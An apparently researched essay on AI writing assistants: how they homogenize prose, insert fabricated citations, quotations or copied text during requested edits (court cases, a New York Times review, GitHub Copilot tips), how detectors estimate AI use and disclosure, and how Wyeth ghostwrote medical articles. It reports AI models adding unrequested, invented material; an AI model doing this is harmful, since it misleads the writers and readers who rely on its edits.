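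In their most direct test, Kosch and colleagues took samples of 25 CHI papers from each year and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. From 2009 to 2020, about 0.39% of phrases did. The share rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–25, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three years before the first papers that could have been written with ChatGPT, and it disappeared when AI use should have been at its highest. This is good evidence against a lasting increase in stock phrases at CHI. It doesn't show whether papers now make more similar arguments, and the conference's rapid growth brought in many new authors, whose writing habits could have hidden a change.

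Inoshita and colleagues found that when an AI model was simply asked to improve student essays, the essays became more alike in how well their parts connected but less alike in how many viewpoints they considered. The same request cut the variance in depth of argument by 47%, while asking for a stronger structure with counterarguments and rebuttals raised it by 89%. However, the students took no part in the rewriting, and more varied scores don't necessarily mean more varied ideas. The model may have added counterarguments more successfully to some essays than to others.

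The experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that giving writers two assistants with different roles can also limit homogenization. Some participants had one assistant, while others had both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The key points of writers with two assistants had an average similarity of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.735 for people writing alone, and their essays were still better than unaided ones.

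In the direct comparison, the advantage of two assistants over one fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it could come from having a second model or from giving the assistants different roles, since the experiment changed both at once. People with two assistants were also more likely to say they felt overwhelmed or confused.

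## What do assistants insert that the writer did not intend?

When Ruth asks an assistant to tidy her letter about Mill Lane, it may add things she never supplied, such as a traffic count, a quotation from a councillor or a reference to a safety study. Unlike homogenization, these additions can be noticed in a single text, and some are easy to check. Several lawyers have told courts that an assistant added invented citations to their briefs when they had asked it only to improve the prose.

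### How an edit can add material

A copy-editor marks changes on a text and leaves the rest alone, but a language model asked to improve a passage usually writes the whole passage again, with the original as part of its input. It reproduces the sentences it leaves unchanged the same way it writes new ones, and nothing in that process guarantees that the original wording will be kept.

Even a very reliable copier will make changes if the text is long enough. Suppose a model departs from the original for no good reason once in every 10,000 tokens. The chance of at least one such change in a brief of 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,200 words, is:

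1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

That error rate is made up, and real departures are probably more common where the text seems incomplete. When lawyers claim in a brief that courts have consistently ruled a certain way, they normally cite some of those rulings. A model trained on many such briefs will tend to predict a citation there, even if the writer left it out. Citations have a regular form (the parties' names, a volume and page number, a court and a year), so a model can easily write one that looks right for a case that doesn't exist.

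### Lawyers who say they asked only for editing

This seems to be what happened in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a federal case in Oregon. A lawyer at the firm Buchalter researched a brief on Westlaw, a legal database, then pasted parts of his draft into Microsoft's Copilot. According to Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), he asked Copilot to improve the writing and pasted the result back without reviewing it. The brief he filed cited two cases that Copilot had made up.

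The brief cited both cases to support a claim that federal courts had "consistently" awarded legal fees at a certain stage of a lawsuit. In a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in Filing from Two >500-Lawyer Firms* (2025), the judge described one of the cases, *Stell v. Cardenas*, as "totally fake". The other, *Page v. Parsons*, shares its name with a real decision by a state appeals court, but the brief attributed it to a federal court.

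The lawyer had a reason to describe his request as editing. Buchalter argued for leniency because he had wanted only "wordsmithing", whereas most of the lawyers that courts had punished for invented citations had used AI for research. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 such cases for the news site Ars Technica in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, and reports that judges in many of them said the simplest way to reduce a penalty was to admit the AI use at once and act humbly.

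The lawyer still admitted breaking his firm's rules, which banned unapproved AI tools and required lawyers to tell their supervisors when they had used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, published part of his declaration in *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) and called his account "quite plausible", but declined to vouch for it. In *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, Judge Simon (2025) imposed no formal sanctions because he was satisfied with the firm's remedies, which included repaying fees and further training. He made no finding about what the lawyer had typed into Copilot, for which a saved copy of the prompt would be better evidence than the lawyer's word.

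Buchalter cited two similar cases from 2025. In *Dastou v. Holmes*, a Massachusetts lawyer said she had used ChatGPT only to check spelling and grammar and to format documents, and hadn't known that it altered them in other ways. In *Vita Law Offices v. Lockridge Grindal Nauen*, a lawyer in a Florida case said that Copilot had inserted false quotations while he was using it for editing. Buchalter chose these cases because they helped its argument, and each lawyer had the same incentive to understate what they had asked the tool to do. Still, their accounts fit a case that Abdulhai and colleagues saw, in which a grammar edit reversed a student's comparison.

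Courts don't always believe such accounts. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 after concluding that she had used AI to draft much, if not all, of her brief and had not been open about it. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to clean up her prose.

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, is also a poor example of an edit gone wrong, because the lawyer seems to have wanted legal sources from the AI tools, although presumably not false ones. He told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run them through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were fabricated, and it fined him $10,000.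 But the opinion, which APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025) reproduces, also records his admission that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues".

Editing can also be hard to distinguish from drafting, because products known for correcting grammar now generate text too. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes a lawyer whose brief had an error in every case citation. The lawyer had used Grammarly and ProWritingAid, both sold as writing aids, and admitted relying on generative AI to write the brief.

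### A formatting request with a paper trail

The best-documented account comes from *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers. An Anthropic data scientist, giving expert evidence, cited an article in the journal *American Statistician*. The footnote, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), gave a title and two authors for an article that does not exist.

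In a declaration quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), one of Anthropic's outside lawyers said she gave Claude a link to a real article her team had found and asked only for a properly formatted citation. She said Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced wording errors into other citations, and the firm's manual check missed all of these errors.

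The footnote supports her. It still contained the link, and someone inventing a source from nothing would be unlikely to attach the address of a real article in the right journal. The address includes the year and a code number for the journal, but not the title or the authors. Claude therefore got right only what a model could have worked out from the link, which suggests that it filled in the rest without opening the page.

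In a court filing, the publishers called the lawyer's account hearsay and argued that the real article mentions margins of error from 10% to 50%, while the expert had proposed 25% (Concord Music, 2025). If so, correcting the citation would still leave the expert with weak support. The magistrate judge struck part of the expert's declaration and, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports, said the citation undermined the credibility of the whole document.

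### The copied book review

An assistant can also insert real text by another writer. In January 2026, the *New York Times* published a freelance critic's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March, a reader told the paper that it resembled a *Guardian* review from August 2025. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) gives some matching passages. Both reviews describe a character as lazy and Machiavellian, and both end by calling the novel a love song, or "song of love", to "a country of contradictions".

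The *Times* added an editors' note, which Lee reproduces in *A clear violation*. According to the note, the critic said that an AI tool had incorporated material from the *Guardian* into his draft and that he had failed to notice and remove it. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* reports that he admitted using the tool to help draft the piece, so it did more than polish his writing.

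The matching passages leave little doubt about the copying, but the only evidence that the tool did it is the critic's word. Blaming a tool is less damaging to a critic than admitting to deliberate plagiarism, but the *Times* treated his reliance on AI as a violation in its own right and stopped working with him. The editors' note also doesn't explain how the tool got the *Guardian*'s text. The tool might have searched the web for reviews of the novel, or the critic might have pasted in the *Guardian* review as background and forgotten about it.

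### How many invented references reach print?

Cases like these can't show how common the problem is. The best figures come from research papers, because their references can be looked up in databases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database entry, for instance because of odd formatting, so the study used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 15 in 1,000 references failed to match before ChatGPT and 19 in 1,000 do now, the study would attribute 4 in 1,000 to AI.

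By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. In PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles, it was 0.27%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 147,000 invented references entered the four collections during 2025.

A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references, identifying 4,046 in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The *Lancet* study also found a steep rise in papers containing a fabricated reference, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

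The two studies give very different rates. Articles in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven articles. The *Lancet* figures for 2025 imply roughly one for every 320 articles. Zhao and colleagues' method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, while a method that identifies individual fakes will miss the convincing ones. The true rate for biomedical papers is probably between the two.

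Automated counts can also be badly wrong. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a real work. When İlter read the references from the surveys' source files instead of from PDFs, only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. Most of the "phantoms" were real references that the software had garbled. Zhao and colleagues also took some of their references from PDFs, but comparing them with a baseline from before ChatGPT removes much of this error, because garbling that was equally common in both periods cancels out.

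İlter describes nine of the 13 references as chimeric, meaning they combine pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, with the correct identifier but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to its title. The footnote in the Anthropic case follows the same pattern, and the brief's version of *Page v. Parsons* resembles it. Anyone who checked only that the link worked would have accepted the Self-Refine reference, and İlter's automated comparison of authors' names caught just two of the nine.

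Conference papers show the same increase. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers at those conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts three invented references at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

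We can't tell from these counts what the authors asked for. A false reference looks the same in a published paper whether the author requested references and didn't check them or the chatbot added it when asked only to improve the grammar. Zhao and colleagues found many papers with a few unmatched references each. They suggest that authors are accepting some AI suggestions without checking them, but unrequested additions would produce the same pattern. In İlter's much smaller sample, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, which looks more like the work of a few careless authors.

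The figures are better evidence of how much false material gets past people whose job is to check it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

### Do professionals catch the errors?

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested this with doctors in a simulation. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

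Depending on the draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65–75%) failed to deal with the error adequately, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. A larger share went out with the error still in them, so doctors edited roughly another 30% without correcting it. Edits are therefore not good evidence that someone has checked a text.

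The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies. The doctors were also checking replies they hadn't written, whereas the Oregon lawyer was getting his own brief back. He knew the material much better but had less reason to look for anything new in it. The simulation can't show which of these differences matters more.

Careful checking also uses up the time an assistant is supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with replies doctors had sent to patients. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the AI drafts often introduced errors and irrelevant details, and correcting them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. People who find an assistant makes them much faster may be saving some of that time by not checking.

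### Text that a provider adds on purpose

The additions so far are side effects of how models write, but a provider can also add text deliberately. In March 2026, an Australian software developer named Zach Manson found an example on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and reviewing code. A colleague had asked GitHub's Copilot to fix a typo in one of Manson's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program with written descriptions for other programmers to read. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*, Copilot fixed the typo and also added a message to the description promoting the use of Copilot through Raycast, another company's search tool. The same message appeared in more than 11,000 pull requests. The news site Neowin put the number containing any such promotion at over 1.5 million.

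According to Briefly's *GitHub backs down, kills Copilot PR 'tips' after backlash*, Manson said he hadn't known that Copilot could edit other users' descriptions. Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice-president, replied that Copilot had been adding such messages to pull requests for some time. In a formal statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI slop is infecting GitHub*, the company denied that GitHub includes advertisements or plans to. It blamed a "programming logic issue" for showing a Copilot "tip" in the wrong context and said that GitHub had removed these tips from pull request comments. Raycast denied having any advertising deal with Microsoft, according to Windows Latest (2026).

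It is well documented that a provider's promotional text ended up in users' work without their asking for it. GitHub's explanation covers only where the tip appeared. Someone at the company must still have written it and set up the software to insert it somewhere. There is no evidence that anyone paid for the placement. Ordinary software probably pasted in the message as fixed text, rather than the language model composing it, because the wording was identical each time and a label in capitals marked the start of the tips.

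A provider could also instruct the model to favour a product, a company or a political position in the prose it writes for users, as researchers did with their slanted assistants. The GitHub case doesn't demonstrate this kind of insertion, which would be much less visible. People counted the Raycast messages by searching for a repeated phrase, but that method wouldn't reveal slanted prose because each user would get different wording.

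### Why most known cases involve citations

An invented citation is unusually easy to catch because it refers to something outside the text. A judge who looks up *Stell v. Cardenas* can find that no such case exists without knowing what the lawyer's first draft said. Zhao and colleagues studied invented titles for much the same reason, calling them the most detectable form of the problem. They believe that citing real sources for claims those sources don't support is both more common and harder to detect.

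The briefs in *Noland* contained both kinds of error. Many of the cases were real but did not discuss the subject for which the lawyer cited them, and the court could find that out only by reading them. The opposing lawyers did not report even the fabricated quotations, and apparently learned of them only when the court raised the issue.

A change of emphasis is even harder to catch, because nothing outside the text contradicts it. To notice it, someone has to compare the new version with the old one or remember what the writer meant, and a reader normally has only the final version.

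Known cases can be very misleading about what assistants usually add, because people catch some kinds of insertion more easily than others. Suppose that assistants make 1,000 unwanted insertions, of which 100 are invented citations and 900 are extra claims or shifts of emphasis. If people catch half of the citations but only 2% of the rest, they will find 50 citations and 18 other insertions. Citations would then make up about 74% of the known cases but only 10% of all insertions. These numbers are made up, but citations will be overrepresented whenever people catch them much more easily than other insertions.

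The setting also skews the evidence, because courts have opposing lawyers and judges with a reason to check, and they publish their decisions. Few people check a letter to a local newspaper that closely. If the assistant adds an invented traffic count to Ruth's letter, a councillor might ask where the number came from, but if it adds that "many residents understand the need for through traffic", the councillor will probably read this as a concession from Ruth.

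## How much AI-assisted writing is published, and how often is it disclosed?

When writers disclose that they used an AI assistant, readers can ask what it changed. Most published writing doesn't include such a disclosure, so researchers have to estimate AI use from the text itself. Some count words typical of AI writing across a large collection, and others run a classifier on each text. These methods can give very different results. For biomedical papers published in 2025, word counts suggest that 77% had some AI help, while a classifier found AI-written passages in 12.4%.

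### Counting telltale words

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves" and "potential". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues used this overuse to estimate that at least 10% of that year's biomedical abstracts were written or edited with a language model, a figure they later raised to 14%. The method can't identify which abstracts these were, because people use the same words without a model's help.

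Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied an improved version of a method for estimating AI use from telltale words to about 1.2 million open-access papers. One of these words is "these". Based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, they expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The 17-point difference underestimates AI use, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

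Let b be the share of abstracts with AI help, h the share that would contain the word without any AI, and m the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The share researchers observe, q, is then:

q = (1 − b)h + bm, which gives b = (q − h) ÷ (m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible value of b:

b ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

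So at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help, if the forecast of 33% is right.

To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted texts that contained at least one word from a larger set, since nearly every AI-assisted text should contain one. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 were AI-assisted, counting a full paper if an assistant was used on any part of it. In passages of about 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For all of 2025, it was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, so much of this use is probably help with English.

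The estimates for full papers depend heavily on the forecast. At least one of the words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. With 83% as the baseline, the formula gives 12 ÷ 17, or about 71%. But if researchers had picked up some of these words from their reading, and 88% of papers would have contained one without any AI help, the estimate would drop to 7 ÷ 12, or about 58%. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, it came within two points of the truth, but the simulated authors never changed their vocabulary, so the test couldn't reveal this problem.

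Authors change their vocabulary, which can skew estimates of AI use based on word frequency. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that words associated with AI have become more common in academics' speech on podcasts, which would make the estimates too high. Authors also learn to delete words like "delve", which would make the estimates too low. In the CHI conference papers, telltale words peaked around 2024 and then faded, so anyone relying on a fixed list might have concluded that authors were using AI less.

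Another approach is to have a model write sample texts and measure m directly. Using this approach, Liang et al. (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in the Nature group of journals. The estimate depends on the model and prompts used to produce the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated 35% and the other 18%.

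### Classifiers and their errors

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a simple classifier. They took 1,400 statements written for the UK Parliament before 2021 and had language models write new versions from summaries. Training gave each word and two-word phrase a positive weight if it was typical of the AI versions and a negative weight if it was typical of the human ones. The classifier adds up the weights for a new text and flags it as AI-generated if the total is zero or more. Most of the estimates below come from Pangram, the commercial detector that researchers also used on the ICLR peer reviews. Pangram uses a neural network, so its decisions are harder to inspect.

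Any classifier will flag some human writing, and how much this matters depends on how common AI text is. Suppose one catches 80% of AI-assisted texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a collection of 1,000 texts, it would produce these results:

| AI-assisted texts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | About 10 | 1.8% |
| 300 (30%) | 240 | 7 | 24.7% |

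When AI text is rare, the classifier's estimate is nearly double the true figure, and most of the writers it flags didn't use AI. When AI text is common, the estimate is too low because the classifier misses far more texts than it wrongly flags.

False alarms can distort estimates from real data too. Pew Research Center ran an open version of Pangram on 490,000 web pages. On .gov sites, it flagged 0.41% of pages in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and 0.76% in January 2026. More than half of the later figure could be false alarms, and the rise could be chance because the samples contained only a few hundred .gov pages. On .com sites, the share rose from 1.09% to 9.35%, an increase that false alarms can't explain.

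A detector's missed cases are harder to measure because researchers seldom know who used AI. One exception is a study of the medical journal JAMA Network Open, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026). The detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of those authors may have used it for less than 10% of the text, which was the study's threshold.

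AI-assisted papers that Pangram missed explain part of the gap between 12.4% and 77%. The lower figure comes from Richard She, who ran Pangram on thousands of biomedical papers, as described in Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). If Pangram also caught only 40% of AI-assisted papers, the true share would be about 31%, still less than half of 77%. Light editing probably explains much of the rest, since an edit can add a "these" without making the passage look AI-written. In a survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. I think that about one biomedical paper in eight has a passage that a model largely wrote, and that well over half have had some AI help.

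### Newspapers, parliaments and campaigns

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, somewhat more than half as AI-generated and the rest as a mix of human and AI writing. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

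At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. It also flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) from before December 2022. False alarms at that rate could account for a seventh of the flagged news articles at the three papers, but very little of the 9.1% flagged across all newspapers. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so their comparison with a competitor, GPTZero, is useful. In a sample, GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI-generated" ones.

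beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) summarises a similar check that the news site Semafor made in August 2026. Of 310 guest columns published in the same three papers over a month, Pangram labelled 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% altogether. Comparing this with the earlier 4.5% would exaggerate the increase, because the 4.5% included columns by staff, which the detector rarely flagged.

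Suvanto and colleagues applied their classifier to written statements in the UK Parliament and motions (proposals from members) in the Swedish parliament. Applied to whole texts, it flagged 2.1% of UK statements from the first four months of 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. It flagged almost none of the texts from before ChatGPT. The UK figure probably represents only five or six statements, since the full UK sample was 4,209 statements over more than five years.

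When one flagged paragraph was enough to flag a whole statement, the rates were higher, at 15.5% in the UK and 9.4% in Sweden. But a typical UK statement has about twelve paragraphs, so the classifier has twelve chances to flag it by mistake. By this measure, it flagged 2.4% of UK statements in 2021 and 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month. False alarms may have become more common as the statements' subjects moved away from those in the training texts, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise to 15.5%.

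For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and social media posts from US candidates between 2023 and 2025. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples. In spending records, the researchers also found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. Text and image detectors found no AI content in the material of 48% of these candidates. Many of the tools organise phone calls or other outreach and don't write anything the public would see, so the 48% isn't the detectors' miss rate.

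### How often writers disclose it

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI writing, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that AI use was by then about 40 times as common as disclosure.

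That ratio is rough. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals want the statement just before the references or in the submission system, so they probably missed some disclosures. They also compared the share of content that was AI-generated with the share of papers that disclosed AI use. If many papers contain a little AI text, there are more than 40 undisclosed users for every disclosed one.

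Journals that ask every author about AI use get more disclosures. The JAMA Network's journals have done so since 2023, and they ask about editing as well as drafting. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions, and that the rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* that authors declared it in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to the BMJ Group. They contrast this with estimates of AI use from earlier studies, which ranged from 28% to 76%, though researchers who sometimes use AI may not have used it in the paper they are submitting.

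The American Association for Cancer Research also requires disclosure. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found signs of AI in 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI.

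| Texts | Signs of AI use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AACR journals, 2024 | 23% of abstracts | Fewer than 25% of authors |
| JAMA Network Open | 11.2% of published papers, as of March 2025 | 4.1% of submissions, 2023–25 |
| Leading journals, early 2025 | About 17% | 0.43% of papers |
| US newspapers, summer 2025 | 9.1% of articles | 7 of 200 flagged articles |
| US campaigns, 2023–25 | 7.6% of text samples | One statement on one website |
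| UK written statements, early 2026 | 15.5% with a flagged paragraph | None found |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 | 9.4% with a flagged paragraph | None found |

The rows aren't comparable, because the researchers used different thresholds and counted different things. The figures for the AACR journals, newspapers and campaigns all come from the detector Pangram, so a systematic error in it would affect all three. But false positives are too rare to explain the gap at the AACR journals, where Pangram flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT.

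Failing to disclose AI use often breaks no rule. Of the 200 newspapers whose flagged articles Russell and colleagues checked by hand, 186 had no public policy on AI. US state laws on AI in elections mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, which does not include a policy page that AI has only tidied up, and the guidelines for parliaments are only advice. Only 35 of the 65 computer science conferences examined in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) had a disclosure policy. Many publishers that do have rules exempt copy-editing, as Gray notes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025).

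The low rate at the JAMA Network is harder to excuse, since the question it asks authors mentions editing. Some authors may still not think of polishing as using AI. Half of those who declared AI use there gave language and editing as the reason, so many do count it, but nobody knows how many others polished their text with AI and answered no. Detectors can't provide that number. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish editing or translation from text that a model wrote from scratch, and He and Bu had the same difficulty. The gap is therefore better evidence of how often readers don't know about AI help than of how often writers break the rules or try to deceive.

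AI wording also doesn't prove that an assistant changed what a text says. Members of the US Congress and their staff use AI to write speeches and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran Pangram on the Congressional Record and on every bill from two Congresses. AI use was widespread, but the bills members proposed were no different. The AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than others, even after Decker allowed for each member's ideology. The model may have made them more progressive, but so may the staff who chose to use it, since Decker found that AI use spread largely as staff moved between offices. Without the staff's notes or first drafts, readers can't tell which it was from the finished speeches.

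## How did medical ghostwriting work, and how was it exposed?

Drug companies paid writers to prepare articles that doctors and academics then published under their own names. Lawsuits later made the early drafts and other working files for some of these articles public. Anyone can now trace some of their arguments from a marketing plan to a published article, which is rarely possible with AI-assisted writing.

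A ghost author contributes substantially to a text but is not named on it. A guest author is listed as an author without having contributed enough to deserve it. Companies often used both together, because an article by a hidden writer still needs a named author.

### From marketing plan to signed article

The fullest account is *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010), which covers Wyeth, an American drug company, and its hormone pills for menopausal women. It draws on about 1,500 documents from litigation in which more than 14,000 people made claims over breast cancer. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, so she was not a neutral reader, but the documents are public and she quotes them at length.

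Wyeth sold Premarin, which contains estrogens, and Prempro, which adds a progestin, another hormone, to reduce the risk of cancer of the womb lining that estrogen can cause. To promote them, it hired several medical communications companies, chiefly DesignWrite. The work began with a publication plan listing the articles Wyeth wanted and the messages they should carry. DesignWrite offered to help decide which data to present, recruit "authors", choose the journals and "position the product appropriately to influence prescribers". Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings about the plan. In 2002, Wyeth's management told the planners to increase the number of positive publications and asked for at least one study a month.

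A DesignWrite employee wrote the first draft of an article and sent it to Wyeth. DesignWrite added Wyeth's comments to a second draft and sent that to the academic who was going to sign it. If the academic had comments, DesignWrite wrote a third draft. It then helped submit the paper and answered the journal's reviewers. In the files, "writer" means the ghostwriter and "author" means the academic named on the paper.

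DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four papers reporting Wyeth's trials of low-dose Prempro. In 1997 it took on 20 review articles, which summarise existing research, at $20,000 each, and it later raised that price to $25,000. DesignWrite counted more than 50 peer-reviewed publications in its work on Premarin and related products between 1997 and 2003. That count comes from a proposal for further work, so it may be too high, and it doesn't show how much the academics contributed to each paper.

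Some of the academics contributed a good deal. Sandra Leiblum, a coauthor of a review on sexuality after menopause, asked DesignWrite whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer". Karen Mittleman, who supervised the writers, had told her that "we become your postdocs!" and promised her complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors in the outline and thought it overstated the role of hormones compared with relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted. Another academic tried and failed to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor.

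Wyeth and DesignWrite generally accepted changes that didn't alter the message. When one author wanted to make a paper on bone loss shorter and more practical, the planners agreed, provided it still said that hormone therapy was the most cost-effective way to prevent such loss. In 1999, a Wyeth employee explained how to reuse articles that other academics had already signed. The employee said new authors should receive Mittleman's draft without the earlier author's changes, because Wyeth owned that version.

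Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth or DesignWrite paid academics to sign ghostwritten articles. The academics had another reason to agree, because universities award prestige and promotion largely for publications, as McHenry points out in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (2010).

### What the articles said and what the trials found

By the 1990s, doctors were prescribing hormones to prevent heart disease and dementia as well as to treat hot flushes. In 1998, a randomised trial known as HERS found that hormones did not prevent heart attacks or similar events in women who already had heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then tested hormones in more than 26,000 women. Its researchers stopped the trial of estrogen with a progestin in 2002, after more than five years, because the treatment was doing harm (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011, *Promotional Tone in Reviews of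 Menopausal Hormone Therapy*). The combination raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke without preventing heart disease, although it reduced fractures. Later analyses also found a higher risk of dementia.

The files show what Wyeth and DesignWrite planned to say on these subjects, and the journals show what appeared.

| Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|
| Progestins "may not be responsible" for breast cancer in hormone users | Laboratory studies give no physiological reason to implicate progestin (2003) |
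| Estrogen does not seem to bring breast cancer back in women who have had it | Observational studies suggest that hormones after diagnosis do not affect recurrence or survival (2001) |
| Risks are "class effects of all HT products" | The Women's Health Initiative results apply to all hormone replacement products (2004) |
| "Future SERMs may be better" | Future SERMs are "eagerly anticipated" (2001) |

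A match doesn't prove that the academic disagreed with the message, or even that the ghostwriter wrote that particular sentence. The planners could have picked somebody who already held the view. The last row is harder to explain that way. In 1999, a ghostwritten article under the name of M. G. Curtis said that doctors still needed better evidence on the risks and benefits of SERMs, a class of drugs that competed with hormone therapy. Wyeth was developing a SERM of its own, and the planners decided to write more favorably about future ones. The 2001 article that looked forward to them also carried Curtis's name.

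The articles also helped Wyeth get around a US law that bars drug companies from promoting a medicine for uses the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. The agency did not treat journal articles as promotion, so Wyeth could use ghostwritten reviews to suggest that estrogen might protect against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or damage to eyesight, and improve ageing skin. One planning document included advice to use review papers to fill gaps in the data.

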